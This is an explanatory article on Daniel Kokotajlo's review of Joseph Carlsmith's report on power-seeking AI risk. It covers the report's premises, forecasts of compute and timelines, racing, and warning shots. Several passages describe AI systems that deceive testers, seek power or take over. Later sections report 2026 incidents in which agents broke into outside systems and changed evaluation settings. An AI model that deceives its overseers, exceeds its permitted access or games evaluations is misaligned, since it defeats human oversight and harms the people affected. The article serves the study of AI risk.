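# Daniel Kokotajlo's review of Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

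## The report, the review and the six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is about a scenario in which people build AI systems that plan and act, and the systems permanently take power away from humanity while pursuing objectives their designers did not intend. Carlsmith put the chance of such an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, at about 5% by 2070. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the report's reviewers, put it at 65%.

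Carlsmith, who has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford, was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the research on AI risk. Kokotajlo was a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies worst-case outcomes from advanced AI. He later worked at OpenAI and then founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that makes forecasts about AI.

### How the review came about

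Carlsmith put the draft online on 28 April 2021 in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* and invited comments. He described it as part of Open Philanthropy's "Worldview Investigations" project, but said it gave his own rough view rather than the foundation's.

Open Philanthropy also asked people for written reviews, partly so that Carlsmith could improve the next version. It chose some reviewers because it expected them to disagree with the report, in one direction or the other, and wanted to hear the best objections. It chose others to see how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react, and found a few through a note to the Global Priorities Institute, a centre for philosophy and economics at Oxford. Few of the reviewers were mainstream machine-learning researchers. The reviews are therefore a good source of objections, but they don't reliably show what experts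 in general think.

Reviewers answered on a form, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which follows the report section by section. In each section they could object to the reasoning, then gave a rough probability for the premise, assuming all the earlier premises were true. A footnote explains these probabilities in terms of bets. Someone who thinks an event is less than 10% likely, for example, would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on a chosen face than if the event happens. The form lists Carlsmith's own probabilities near the end, followed by a separate question about the overall risk. So the reviewers knew his figures when they gave theirs, and they could estimate the overall risk without multiplying their probabilities for the premises. Kokotajlo gave a number for every premise. Soares (2021) didn't keep to the format, and *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is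 power-seeking AI an existential risk?'* presents his objections as free-standing comments with Carlsmith's replies between them.

Kokotajlo finished his review by mid-December 2021, though some references date it to 2022. Aschenbrenner's answers in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021) are dated 10 August, so reviewing was under way by that summer. Carlsmith posted the collected reviews, with his responses, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) on 16 December. According to the post's edit notes, he later added only Eli Lifland's review (October 2022), Ben Levinstein's (July 2023) and a set by superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests (October 2023), so Kokotajlo's review was in the original post. The wrong year may come from the report itself, to which Carlsmith added a note in May 2022 raising his own estimate to above 10%.

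### What an APS system is

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, after three properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

Advanced capability means that a system beats even the most skilled people at one or more kinds of work that, done well enough, would bring "significant power in today's world". Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, military or political strategy, and persuasion. This requirement is weaker than human-level AI or superintelligence. A system could meet it in one domain and be useless in others, and a collection of smaller systems working together can count as one system. Ben Garfinkel, a reviewer who worked on AI governance, suggested on Open Philanthropy's form that the definition should instead require the ability to gain lasting power over users. Carlsmith preferred to keep "today" fixed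 at 2021, because everyone else may have better defences by the time APS systems exist, and a system that would have been formidable in 2021 might then gain little power.

Systems with agentic planning "make and execute plans, in pursuit of objectives", and they base these plans on models of the world. Carlsmith's main example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. On his definition, a system doesn't need an explicit formula for its objective, and the objective doesn't have to be simple or long-term. A system qualifies if people can predict its behaviour by supposing that it uses a model to choose actions whose outcomes rate highly. A thermostat doesn't qualify, and neither does a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request, unless it writes the plan to promote some objective of its own.

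A system has strategic awareness if the models it uses in planning "represent with reasonable accuracy the causal upshot of gaining and maintaining power" over people or the physical environment. Roughly, the system could work out what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, about as well as a human could, and would use the answer in its planning. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is an agentic planner by Carlsmith's standard but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game of Go.

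AlphaGo also became the test case in an argument about what planning is. The program combines neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores many possible sequences of moves from the current position and favours those that turn out well. A network can also run alone, taking in the board and putting out a move in a single pass. In the online discussion of the reviews, Garfinkel argued that only the version with tree search is planning. He said that a planner can improve its decisions without any new learning, as a chess player does by thinking through possible lines. A network run alone, he argued, can't use extra time to improve its move.

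Kokotajlo agreed that the bare network was probably not simulating moves in much detail. But he thought it could in principle, and that a bigger network trained for longer eventually would, because the simplest circuit that scores well would do something like that. Garfinkel doubted this. Planning tends to take many sequential steps, the number of layers limits how many fit into one pass, and he thought eight layers were far too few. He allowed, though, that an extremely deep network might plan in some looser sense. Kokotajlo granted the point about eight layers and noted that people often take seconds or minutes over such a decision, at roughly 100 sequential steps per second.

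Carlsmith traced the disagreement to two meanings of "planning". He used it to mean that a system runs something like simulations and its output depends on them in the right way. Garfinkel also required that the simulations leave the system with a better policy, or overall mapping from inputs to actions. Suppose a system meets a position, thinks, moves, and then meets the same position again. On Garfinkel's definition, its earlier thinking should enable it to do better this time. Carlsmith's definition doesn't require this, so a system that does exactly as before can still count as a planner.

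Carlsmith conceded that planners of Garfinkel's kind are scarier, since they can change their behaviour without new data, but his argument needs only the weaker kind. A system that models the effects of its actions can notice that power would help with its objectives and act on that at once, whether or not the thinking leaves any trace. This seems right, but a looser definition of planning makes it more likely that people will build systems that count as APS, and lets one infer less about how dangerous a given APS system would be. Garfinkel himself thought the question about single-pass networks had little practical importance. As evidence, he wanted to see models that do dramatically better when they have more time to think. Language models that reason at length before answering, a type that OpenAI first released in 2024, do this.

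### The six premises

A system is PS-misaligned (PS stands for power-seeking) if problems with its objectives dispose it to seek power in ways its designers did not intend. It is practically PS-aligned if it does not seek power in such ways on any input it actually receives, even if some other input might cause it to.

Carlsmith's premises all concern the period up to 2070, a date he chose so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims come true or fail. With the short labels from the reviewers' form, they are:

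1. Timelines: it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned in use than to build ones that would not be, but which are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway".
4. High-impact failures: some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways, say by causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them (in 2021 dollars).
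5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will scale up, in aggregate, until it has permanently disempowered roughly all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

The probability of each premise is conditional on all those before it. For example, Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment is the chance that AI disempowers humanity by 2070, given that APS systems are feasible, the incentives are strong, alignment is hard, and misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage.

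The incentives premise can hold even if nobody wants strategic awareness for its own sake. If people will buy tables, and a firm can only make flammable ones, the firm has an incentive to make those. Carlsmith expects planning and awareness to be useful for many tasks. He also thinks the available techniques might produce them anyway, or that they might emerge as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated. His main remaining doubt is that the combination may be less useful than it looks, e.g. because collections of specialised systems can do the same tasks.

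Alignment difficulty is hard to judge because it is a comparison. Carlsmith expects a fully PS-aligned system to be very difficult to build with anything like current machine learning, where developers select for measurable behaviour and do not directly control the objectives behind it. He is much less sure about practical alignment. Selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot, and developers can restrict what a system can do and where they use it. But a system might pretend to be better aligned than it is, or someone might knowingly deploy a risky system for profit.

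Garfinkel found this the least convincing part of the report. He wrote on Open Philanthropy's form that planes crash unless engineers take great care, whereas no sensible way of making trousers results in ones that explode, even though someone could fill the pockets with gunpowder. He considered it an open question where on this spectrum an AI that kills everyone would fall. Carlsmith replied that much of the worry rests on the idea that power-seeking is a natural failure for strategically aware planners, because power helps with so many objectives. If that idea is false, he added, "things are really looking up".

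Carlsmith compares the trillion-dollar threshold with the costs of past disasters: about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina, about $770 billion for the Chernobyl accident and, by one estimate, $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States. Garfinkel was still unsure what kind of damage to picture, since a financial crash, a leaked pathogen and a policy that slows growth would require very different degrees of misalignment. He would have preferred to skip the premise and estimate disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that the threshold was ambiguous and added that AI systems might also outgrow human institutions without doing any "damage" in the ordinary sense.

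Carlsmith counts as disempowerment both extinction and futures in which people survive but lack the resources or opportunities to pursue their ends. He leaves open whether humanity should eventually share power with AI systems, but treats disempowerment as a catastrophe because nobody would have chosen it.

### The two sets of probabilities

The figures below are those in Carlsmith's summary of the reviews.

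| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 77% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 75% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 90% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 98% |
| Overall risk by 2070 | 5% | 65% |

Carlsmith multiplied his six answers to get his overall figure. Kokotajlo distrusted the multiplication and gave a figure higher than the product of his own answers. They nearly agree that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, and they are not far apart on whether anyone will be able to build APS systems by 2070. They disagree most about disempowerment, i.e. whether humanity could still recover after a trillion dollars of damage.

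This outline of Kokotajlo's objections relies on Carlsmith's summary and Kokotajlo's comments in the online discussion, not on the wording of the review. Kokotajlo expected APS systems much sooner, with a median date of 2030. He thought strong incentives highly likely and alignment likely to be difficult. In his view, a lot of optimism depends on warning shots, visible but recoverable AI failures that could prompt people to act before a worse one, and there are many ways that suitable ones might not occur. He was pessimistic about civilisation's response in any case, and thought disempowerment very likely once high-impact failures had begun. He also suspected that the six-step argument commits the multiple-stage fallacy, the alleged error of reaching too low a probability by splitting an event into many steps and multiplying their probabilities. His last argument, which the summary calls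 "minimal deference to pessimists", is presumably that giving even a little weight to the views of the most worried researchers should raise the estimate.

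## The case for APS systems by about 2030

Kokotajlo's median date for APS systems was 2030, and he gave the timelines premise a probability of 77%. These estimates imply a 50% chance of APS systems by 2030, 27% between 2030 and 2070, and 23% later or never. If 2030 passed without them, the chance for the next forty years would be only 54% (27 out of 50) on the same estimates. He expected developers to increase training computation unusually fast in the 2020s, and thought this would quite likely be enough to produce APS systems.

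### Twelve orders of magnitude

The argument comes from Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), which builds on a forecasting model by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Cotra gave a probability distribution for how much computation it would take to train transformative AI using only the ideas available in 2020. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. She then estimated how fast computing would get cheaper, how much more developers would spend, and how much algorithmic progress would lower the requirement. In the model, transformative AI arrives when developers can afford to train it. Her median requirement was about 10³⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic), and her median date was a little after 2050.

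GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and so did AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft. Cotra's median was therefore 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, above the large training runs of the time. To get a feel for that gap, Kokotajlo imagined that computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016, and asked what AI projects could have built by the end of 2020. He had five suggestions:

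- OmegaStar is AlphaStar enlarged to the size of a human brain. It trains on the 30,000 games in the Steam library, and on predicting text, images and video.
- Amp(GPT-7) is a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters inside a "bureaucracy" of calls to itself, which split up tasks, check results and leave notes for later calls.
- Crystal Nights reruns evolution in a virtual world that favours intelligence. Cotra put the cost of rerunning evolution at about 10⁴¹ FLOP, so this version would have to be a million times more efficient.
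- Skunkworks designs machines by simulating many variations of a prototype over a thousand generations.
- Neuromorph starts from a brain scan, fills in the missing details at random, and then adjusts the simulated brain over 100,000 generations.

Kokotajlo put the chance of transformative AI in this scenario at 90%. He would have said 99% if he had not allowed for unknowns and other people's disagreement. Cotra's distribution implied about 50%.

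He worked out how a more modest answer of 80% would change the dates. Raising Cotra's 50% to 80% without changing the shape of the curve below 10³⁵ FLOP multiplies every probability there by 1.6. The 30% chance her model gave by a little after 2040 becomes 48%, so the median moves about ten years earlier.

That gives a median near 2040, so reaching 2030 requires a further step. Kokotajlo did not expect anyone to have 12 more OOMs soon. In the discussion of *Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute*, he suggested that developers would cross at most about 6 in the short term. The forecast for 2030 therefore depends on how much probability lies within the first 6.

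In December 2021 Kokotajlo argued to Carlsmith that someone who puts 80% probability on the required computation being within 12 OOMs should put about half of that, 40%, within 6. An even spread gives each OOM 6.7 percentage points. Someone who puts only 20% within the first 6 OOMs, or 3.3 points each, must put 60% in the next 6, or 10 points each. That leaves only 20% for everything beyond, including the possibility that no amount of computation is enough. The probability per OOM then has to rise towards 12 OOMs and drop sharply afterwards. Kokotajlo thought this overconfident, because nobody can distinguish so finely between two outlandish amounts of computation.

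Kokotajlo expected developers to cross 5 or 6 OOMs in a decade. If the probability is spread evenly across 12 OOMs, an 80% chance that 12 OOMs are enough implies a 33% to 40% chance of APS systems by 2030. His own figure of 90% implies 38% to 45%. He also thought that if 8 OOMs were enough, developers would probably cross them by 2030, because spending would rise as they got close. Counting 8 OOMs by 2030 raises the estimate based on his 90% to 60%. His median of 2030 means a 50% chance by then, which falls between these results.

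Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in the comments on the post that the long-run trend was only about 2 orders of magnitude a decade, so 6 would take thirty years. Kokotajlo replied that he was assuming something like that trend plus a large rise in spending. Cotra thought spending would take decades to reach a trillion dollars, but Kokotajlo thought it might do so by 2030.

### Objections to the argument

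Several readers doubted that a thought experiment about 12 OOMs could raise the probability for 6. One gave the example of someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that 5 OOMs will be enough, almost entirely because one approach might work with that amount, and a 30% chance that it will take 13 or more. This person then learns that a different approach would very probably work with 12. The reader argued that they should move most of the 30% down to 12 or below, but leave the 20% unchanged because they have learned nothing about the first approach.

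This objection seems right about how to update, and it counts against scaling up the whole lower part of Cotra's curve. It also weakens Kokotajlo's argument from smoothness, since the compute-heavy approach is a reason to expect a bump near 12 OOMs. A direct reason to think that smaller projects might work would help him more. He asked whether a version of OmegaStar with only 6 extra OOMs was much less likely to succeed, or whether the reasons for doubt were basically the same. But he had deliberately avoided sketching designs at that scale because he was uneasy about publishing plans for powerful AI.

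Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, criticized Neuromorph. He estimated that the same kind of search on a simulated *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, would cost about $3, yet as far as he knew nobody had produced a convincing simulated worm. Kokotajlo considered Neuromorph the least promising of the five but still more likely than not to work. He later admitted that he didn't know the worm research well enough to say. He also thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that language-model scaling would level off within 6 orders of magnitude, in which case Amp(GPT-7) would probably fail.

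Carlsmith's main worry was that the argument relies on a trillion being an impressively large number, without a real model of how computation turns into capabilities. He wanted to see the method tried on earlier eras without hindsight, by asking what probability people would have given to each previous millionfold increase.

Kokotajlo answered that a trillion didn't feel like anything to him, which was why he had described concrete projects. He thought the method would have done fine in the past, because there were no scaling trends to extrapolate then. He said that if someone had described GPT-7 to leading AI researchers in 2010, they would have doubted that it could even write grammatical English. Training computation was also growing by only 1 or 2 OOMs a decade at that time, so a high probability within 12 OOMs would not have implied a near date. In his view, there was also reason in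 advance to expect the 2020s to be special, because the largest networks would be approaching the size of the human brain. He conceded that he had never properly spelled out the case that projects like OmegaStar would be transformative.

Carlsmith also tried the exercise himself, making up the numbers as he went along. He gave a 35% chance that systems like GPT-7 would be enough for an APS system. If they weren't, he gave a 40% chance that AlphaStar-style training with some help from evolution-like search would be, which adds 26 points (40% of the remaining 65%). He gave everything else 10% of what was left, or about 4 points. The total was 65% within 12 OOMs.

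He gave a 25% chance of APS systems within 6 OOMs. He took off 5 points for the practical work of collecting data, running experiments and persuading someone to spend perhaps $50 billion on one training run, and arrived at about 20% by 2030, plus a little for new techniques. This was higher than his usual estimate, and he suspected the exercise was distorting his judgement.

Carlsmith and Kokotajlo nearly agreed on the shape of the distribution. Carlsmith at first thought Kokotajlo was demanding an even spread. Once he understood the point about sharp peaks, he accepted something like it for anyone who starts from 80%. His own 65% left more probability above 12 OOMs, so he could put most of his probability above 6 OOMs without a sharp drop, and Kokotajlo accepted this.

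They also agreed that the trends in GPT models would probably continue for the next few orders of magnitude, but disagreed about what would follow. Carlsmith argued that better text prediction and higher exam scores might not amount to an APS system. He quoted a new DeepMind paper on its language model Gopher, which found that scale helped less with mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense. Kokotajlo remarked that 20% by 2030 was not much different from his 50% for making decisions. Carlsmith thought the difference could well matter, particularly if early arrival makes the risk much higher.

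In a later comment, Kokotajlo guessed that Carlsmith's figures put the halfway point at about 10 OOMs. He entered this into an online model of AI take-off, the passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI, and got a 50% chance of a singularity by 2033. The model has its own assumptions about spending and progress, so Carlsmith's figures did not commit him to that date. But the result suggests that the two men disagreed less about the computation required than about the dates.

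### How Kokotajlo used Cotra's model

Kokotajlo explained years later that he had gone through Cotra's spreadsheet and changed each setting to the value he found most plausible, which gave a median of around 2030. The amount of computation required made the biggest difference, so he dropped his smaller criticisms and wrote about that. He also worried that the requirement would fall faster than Cotra projected. She assumed that better algorithms would halve it every two to three and a half years, but one study she drew on, of image-recognition systems, had found a halving time of 16 months.

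Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of Cotra's approach, objected that if the same model can yield 2030 or 2050, people are starting with an intuition and then looking for settings that match it. Kokotajlo replied that, as far as he could tell, working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he granted that they still play a central part in his forecasts. The 2030 median is therefore less well supported than the arithmetic might make it seem. Kokotajlo used the model to find which assumptions mattered and had to state them, but he chose the most important one by judgement.

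### The forecast against the systems of 2026

Training computation has grown about as fast as he expected. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, or 6 to 7 OOMs a decade. It estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 3.2 OOMs more than GPT-3 five years earlier.

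Growth may be slowing. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Chip sales don't measure the size of the largest training run, but if that size grew 2.5-fold a year from mid-2025, it would still be about 5 OOMs above GPT-3's by mid-2030.

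APS systems already exist if any system has all three of Carlsmith's properties. Advanced capability is the easiest to establish, because a system needs to beat the best humans in only one domain that would have conferred significant power in 2021. In mathematics, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. How much power a proof confers is debatable, but code-breaking confers power more clearly. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

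The agentic planning condition also looks satisfied. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. A system can't do this without choosing steps for their effects and revising them when they fail. These agents carry out the plans they make, and Carlsmith's definition doesn't require objectives to be long-term or formed by the system itself, so an objective that an engineer sets for a single job can count.

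Strategic awareness is harder to judge. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI reported that five agents had also run commands on its own research computers and changed evaluation settings. These agents gained access to systems because it helped with a task, which is close to what the definition describes.

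Yet the definition also requires a planner to be reasonably accurate about what would happen if it gained and kept power. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude models that broke into real outside systems after being told they were in a simulation, and that discounted evidence to the contrary. A planner that is wrong about whether its targets are real is to that extent wrong about the consequences of its plans. Even when a model can explain what would happen if it resisted shutdown, it is also hard to show that it uses that knowledge when it plans.

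The best systems of 2026 probably count as APS systems under Carlsmith's wording, though someone who reads "reasonable accuracy" strictly could disagree. If they do count, this favours Kokotajlo's forecast, since he thought arrival by 2030 was 2.5 times as likely as Carlsmith did. But the post about 12 OOMs concerned transformative AI, a more demanding milestone, and AI had not brought about anything like a second industrial revolution by December 2026.

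Developers also did more than enlarge the systems of 2020. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four drivers of recent progress: initial training on large datasets, reinforcement learning (training by reward), more time to reason when answering, and software that lets models act as agents. Carlsmith's point about Gopher therefore wasn't simply wrong, since the Gopher paper expressed doubt that scale alone would bring breakthroughs in mathematics, and developers added other methods. Kokotajlo anticipated the agent software fairly well with Amp(GPT-7), which would write notes to itself and divide up tasks.

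### Current forecasts

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project now forecasts more specific milestones. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

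In August the AI Futures Project tried forecasting from three measures: the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the revenue of the leading company, and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest calculation uses uplift minus one, so that no speed-up counts as zero. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one was doubling every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. The three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging, although its members had chosen the inputs by judgement.

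The newest update, from 10 November, is much more urgent. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They inferred that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

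All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

The update depends heavily on METR's estimate of the speed-up, but METR would not have been surprised by a true value anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these unlikely to change the main conclusions. Their simpler extrapolations of current trends put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Mowshowitz (2026) collected reactions to the METR estimate in *Quickly, There's No Time*.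 The alignment researcher Paul Christiano now considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but many others remain sceptical.

Other forecasters give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The milestones differ, but this can hardly explain a gap of about twenty years, since the panel's milestone is easier in one respect, requiring AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals rather than top experts. The assumption of no slowdown may explain some of the gap, and so may the timing of the survey, which took place in April and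 May, before METR's estimate. Todd also found that both groups had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress, superforecasters more than experts.

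## Competition, warning shots and the deployment of misaligned systems

Even if APS systems arrive early and are hard to align, people might decline to use them. Carlsmith points out that if engineers couldn't stop planes from crashing, people would stop flying, and there would soon be few crashes. He therefore has to explain why a developer would deploy a system that will later seek power against the developer's wishes. He answers that such a system may be extremely useful and may pass every test, and that a developer with rivals can't easily wait for better evidence.

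### Why a dangerous system can look attractive

Misalignment that shows up early is mostly a commercial problem. A cleaning robot that kills people's cats won't sell, so its maker will fix it or abandon it. Carlsmith worries more about a system that follows instructions well and would seek power only in situations testers never tried. Developers can't try every situation in advance, and a system with long-term goals might behave well in tests because it expects to gain influence once people rely on it.

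The argument doesn't depend on deception. Carlsmith imagines genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans. In return for food and entertainment, they will design vaccines, plan election campaigns and make people rich, but they would seize power if that brought them more food and entertainment. Even if everyone knew this, there would be great pressure during a pandemic to let the chimpanzees design a vaccine, and politicians and companies that refused their help would lose to those that accepted it.

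A developer also keeps the profit from a risky system, while most of the harm would fall on other people, as with carbon emissions. An AI catastrophe could hurt the developer too, perhaps immediately, whereas climate change rarely does this to a polluter. But one more deployment may add little to the total risk, so a selfish developer may find it worth taking. Safety work also takes time, so a company with a close rival has a reason to do less of it, which gives the rival the same reason. Carlsmith thinks such a race is possible but not inevitable. Drug companies also compete to be first, and he suggests that regulation, legal liability and the market may stop them from cutting back on safety to win.

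Having more developers raises the chance that at least one deploys an unsafe system, even if none of them is racing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five developers can build APS systems and that each independently has a 10% chance of deploying an unsafe one. The chance that none of them does is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one does is 41%. With two developers it would be 19%. If racing doubled each developer's chance to 20%, the chance that at least one of the five deploys an unsafe system would be 67%.

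This result depends on the assumption of independence. If all five relied on the same alignment method, and it worked either for everyone or for nobody, the chance of a failure would stay at 10%, but a failure would involve all five. Carlsmith adds that developers who spend less on safety may be able to improve their systems faster, in which case the least careful could end up with the most powerful systems.

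### What Kokotajlo has said about racing

Carlsmith's summary of Kokotajlo's review does not list racing among the main objections. A race would strengthen several of the listed objections, such as the doubts about warning shots and society's response, but none of them depends on a race.

Kokotajlo was more explicit in a later online exchange, which was about whether humanity could survive with almost no progress on alignment. He said that AI companies were leaving out even very basic safety measures because they didn't think the problem was serious and were "under competitive pressure to race". The other person relied on an essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, which describes how fairly basic precautions might be enough. Kokotajlo liked the essay but gave this approach only about a 10% chance of success, mainly because he expected events to move too fast for companies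 to take the precautions.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025, centres on a race between AI developers. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him about it, describes it as a path to artificial general intelligence by 2027 and an AI takeover by 2030. In the scenario, an American company finds signs that its newest system is misaligned while a Chinese rival is only months behind. The people in charge must decide whether to slow down, and in the ending where they do not, the AI takes over. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a summary of the interview, says that real companies avoid effective security measures because these would slow them down.

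His group, the AI Futures Project, has since proposed a way out of the race. Its post *How to pace the US frontier* describes *AI 2040: Plan A* as a plan for an international effort to control when anyone develops AI above a given level of capability. In *AI 2040*, countries coordinate before they introduce serious regulation at home. The later post suggests that in reality it may be better to start with domestic regulation, so the United States might restrain its own companies before it has an agreement with China.

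### How an early date makes the later premises worse

When Carlsmith put his draft online in April 2021, Kokotajlo objected that the probabilities of the premises depended on when APS systems arrived. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 50% if they arrived by 2035. In that case he expected fewer warning shots (he "would argue zero") and less time for alignment research and for prestigious people to start taking the problem seriously.

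Kokotajlo expected a fast take-off in this case too. If developers could reach APS systems soon by enlarging their models, they could probably get much more capable ones by enlarging them a bit further. This would leave researchers little time to study the early systems and policymakers little time to react. The institutions responding would be about as competent as those then handling COVID. Even if there were warning shots, he expected people to patch over the problems, perhaps delaying the disaster a little, while AI risk became a partisan issue on which the truth was hard to find.

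Kokotajlo conceded that an early date would not make systems more inclined to deceive people or disempower humanity, but he thought it would make them more capable of doing so. He seems to have kept the general view that an early date is more dangerous. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by MIRI, a research group that works on AI risk, reports that he said on a podcast that he was much less pessimistic about superintelligence built after 2030. The writer was recalling the podcast from memory.

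Carlsmith disagreed on four points. He was less convinced that practical alignment would be hard once people could build APS systems at all, or that people would want to deploy misaligned systems, whether because the systems had deceived them or for other reasons. He thought early APS systems did not imply a fast take-off, because a method that produces *some* such systems might not quickly produce ones far better than humans at nearly everything. He was also more confident that something like present-day humanity could prevent failures large enough to disempower humanity, especially after warning shots, which he expected both before and after 2035.

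Carlsmith is nevertheless quite pessimistic about what warning shots can achieve. People may recognise a problem without being able to solve it, and a quick fix may hide it. For example, a developer who penalises a system for lying may teach it to tell only the lies that nobody will detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which attempts at power-seeking would fail, so warnings may become rarer as the danger grows. Some developers may also carry on even when everyone knows about the problem. Carlsmith notes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. He and Kokotajlo agreed that a warning might not be enough, but disagreed about whether one would come and how much it was likely to help.

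### The nuclear-winter analogy

Kokotajlo also objected to Carlsmith's optimism, which implied only about a 10% chance that APS systems would disempower humanity once they were feasible and strongly incentivised. He thought the reasons for it proved too much. Someone could argue in the same way that nuclear winter had been unlikely over the past century, because states would not build enough weapons to cause one, near misses would frighten them into adding safeguards, and leaders would de-escalate if a bomb did go off.

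Kokotajlo thought the real probability was above 10% and that humanity had been lucky. He cited the record of close calls and the "anthropic shadow", the idea that a record without catastrophe is weak evidence of safety when a catastrophe would have left fewer people to observe it. He also considered nuclear winter an easier problem than misaligned AI. Most people can see that nuclear weapons are dangerous, but a misaligned AI might be a popular and profitable product. Engineers also know much more about adding safeguards to a weapon than about aligning an AI.

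Carlsmith replied that he wasn't relying on so general an argument. He was optimistic partly for a reason specific to AI, that practical alignment might not be very hard. He also questioned the nuclear figure. A large war might not put enough smoke into the stratosphere to cause a nuclear winter, and he thought it highly questionable that a nuclear winter would permanently disempower or kill nearly everyone. He added that nuclear weapons exist to destroy things and that states point them at each other under mutually assured destruction, while many AI deployments would involve nothing similar. But he had some sympathy for a narrower version of the argument. Given the history of nuclear weapons, climate change and laboratory accidents, he thought the chance that people will deploy a technology that risks global catastrophe, and continue after clear evidence of the risk, "can't be that low".

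Only the narrower version of the analogy seems to hold up. It supports a high probability that someone will deploy a dangerous system despite warnings, but it gives little support to Kokotajlo's 95% probability of disempowerment, because nuclear history contains many near misses and no case of humanity permanently losing control.

### Rivals as a check on misaligned AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a reviewer who later worked at OpenAI, expected competition to reduce the danger. On Open Philanthropy's form, he described society as a collection of "depraved agents" that keep each other in check. He wrote that China has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, and that Amazon is powerful and not very aligned with everyone else's goals, yet rivals and institutions constrain both. He expected an APS system to face the same kind of opposition, along with many specialised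 AIs built for tasks such as cyber defence. If it got out of hand, he thought, governments could stop chip shipments or destroy its data centres.

Aschenbrenner thought it especially unlikely that many different AIs would fail in the same way and cooperate to deceive people. The military AIs of the United States and China, for example, would have instructions to fight each other.

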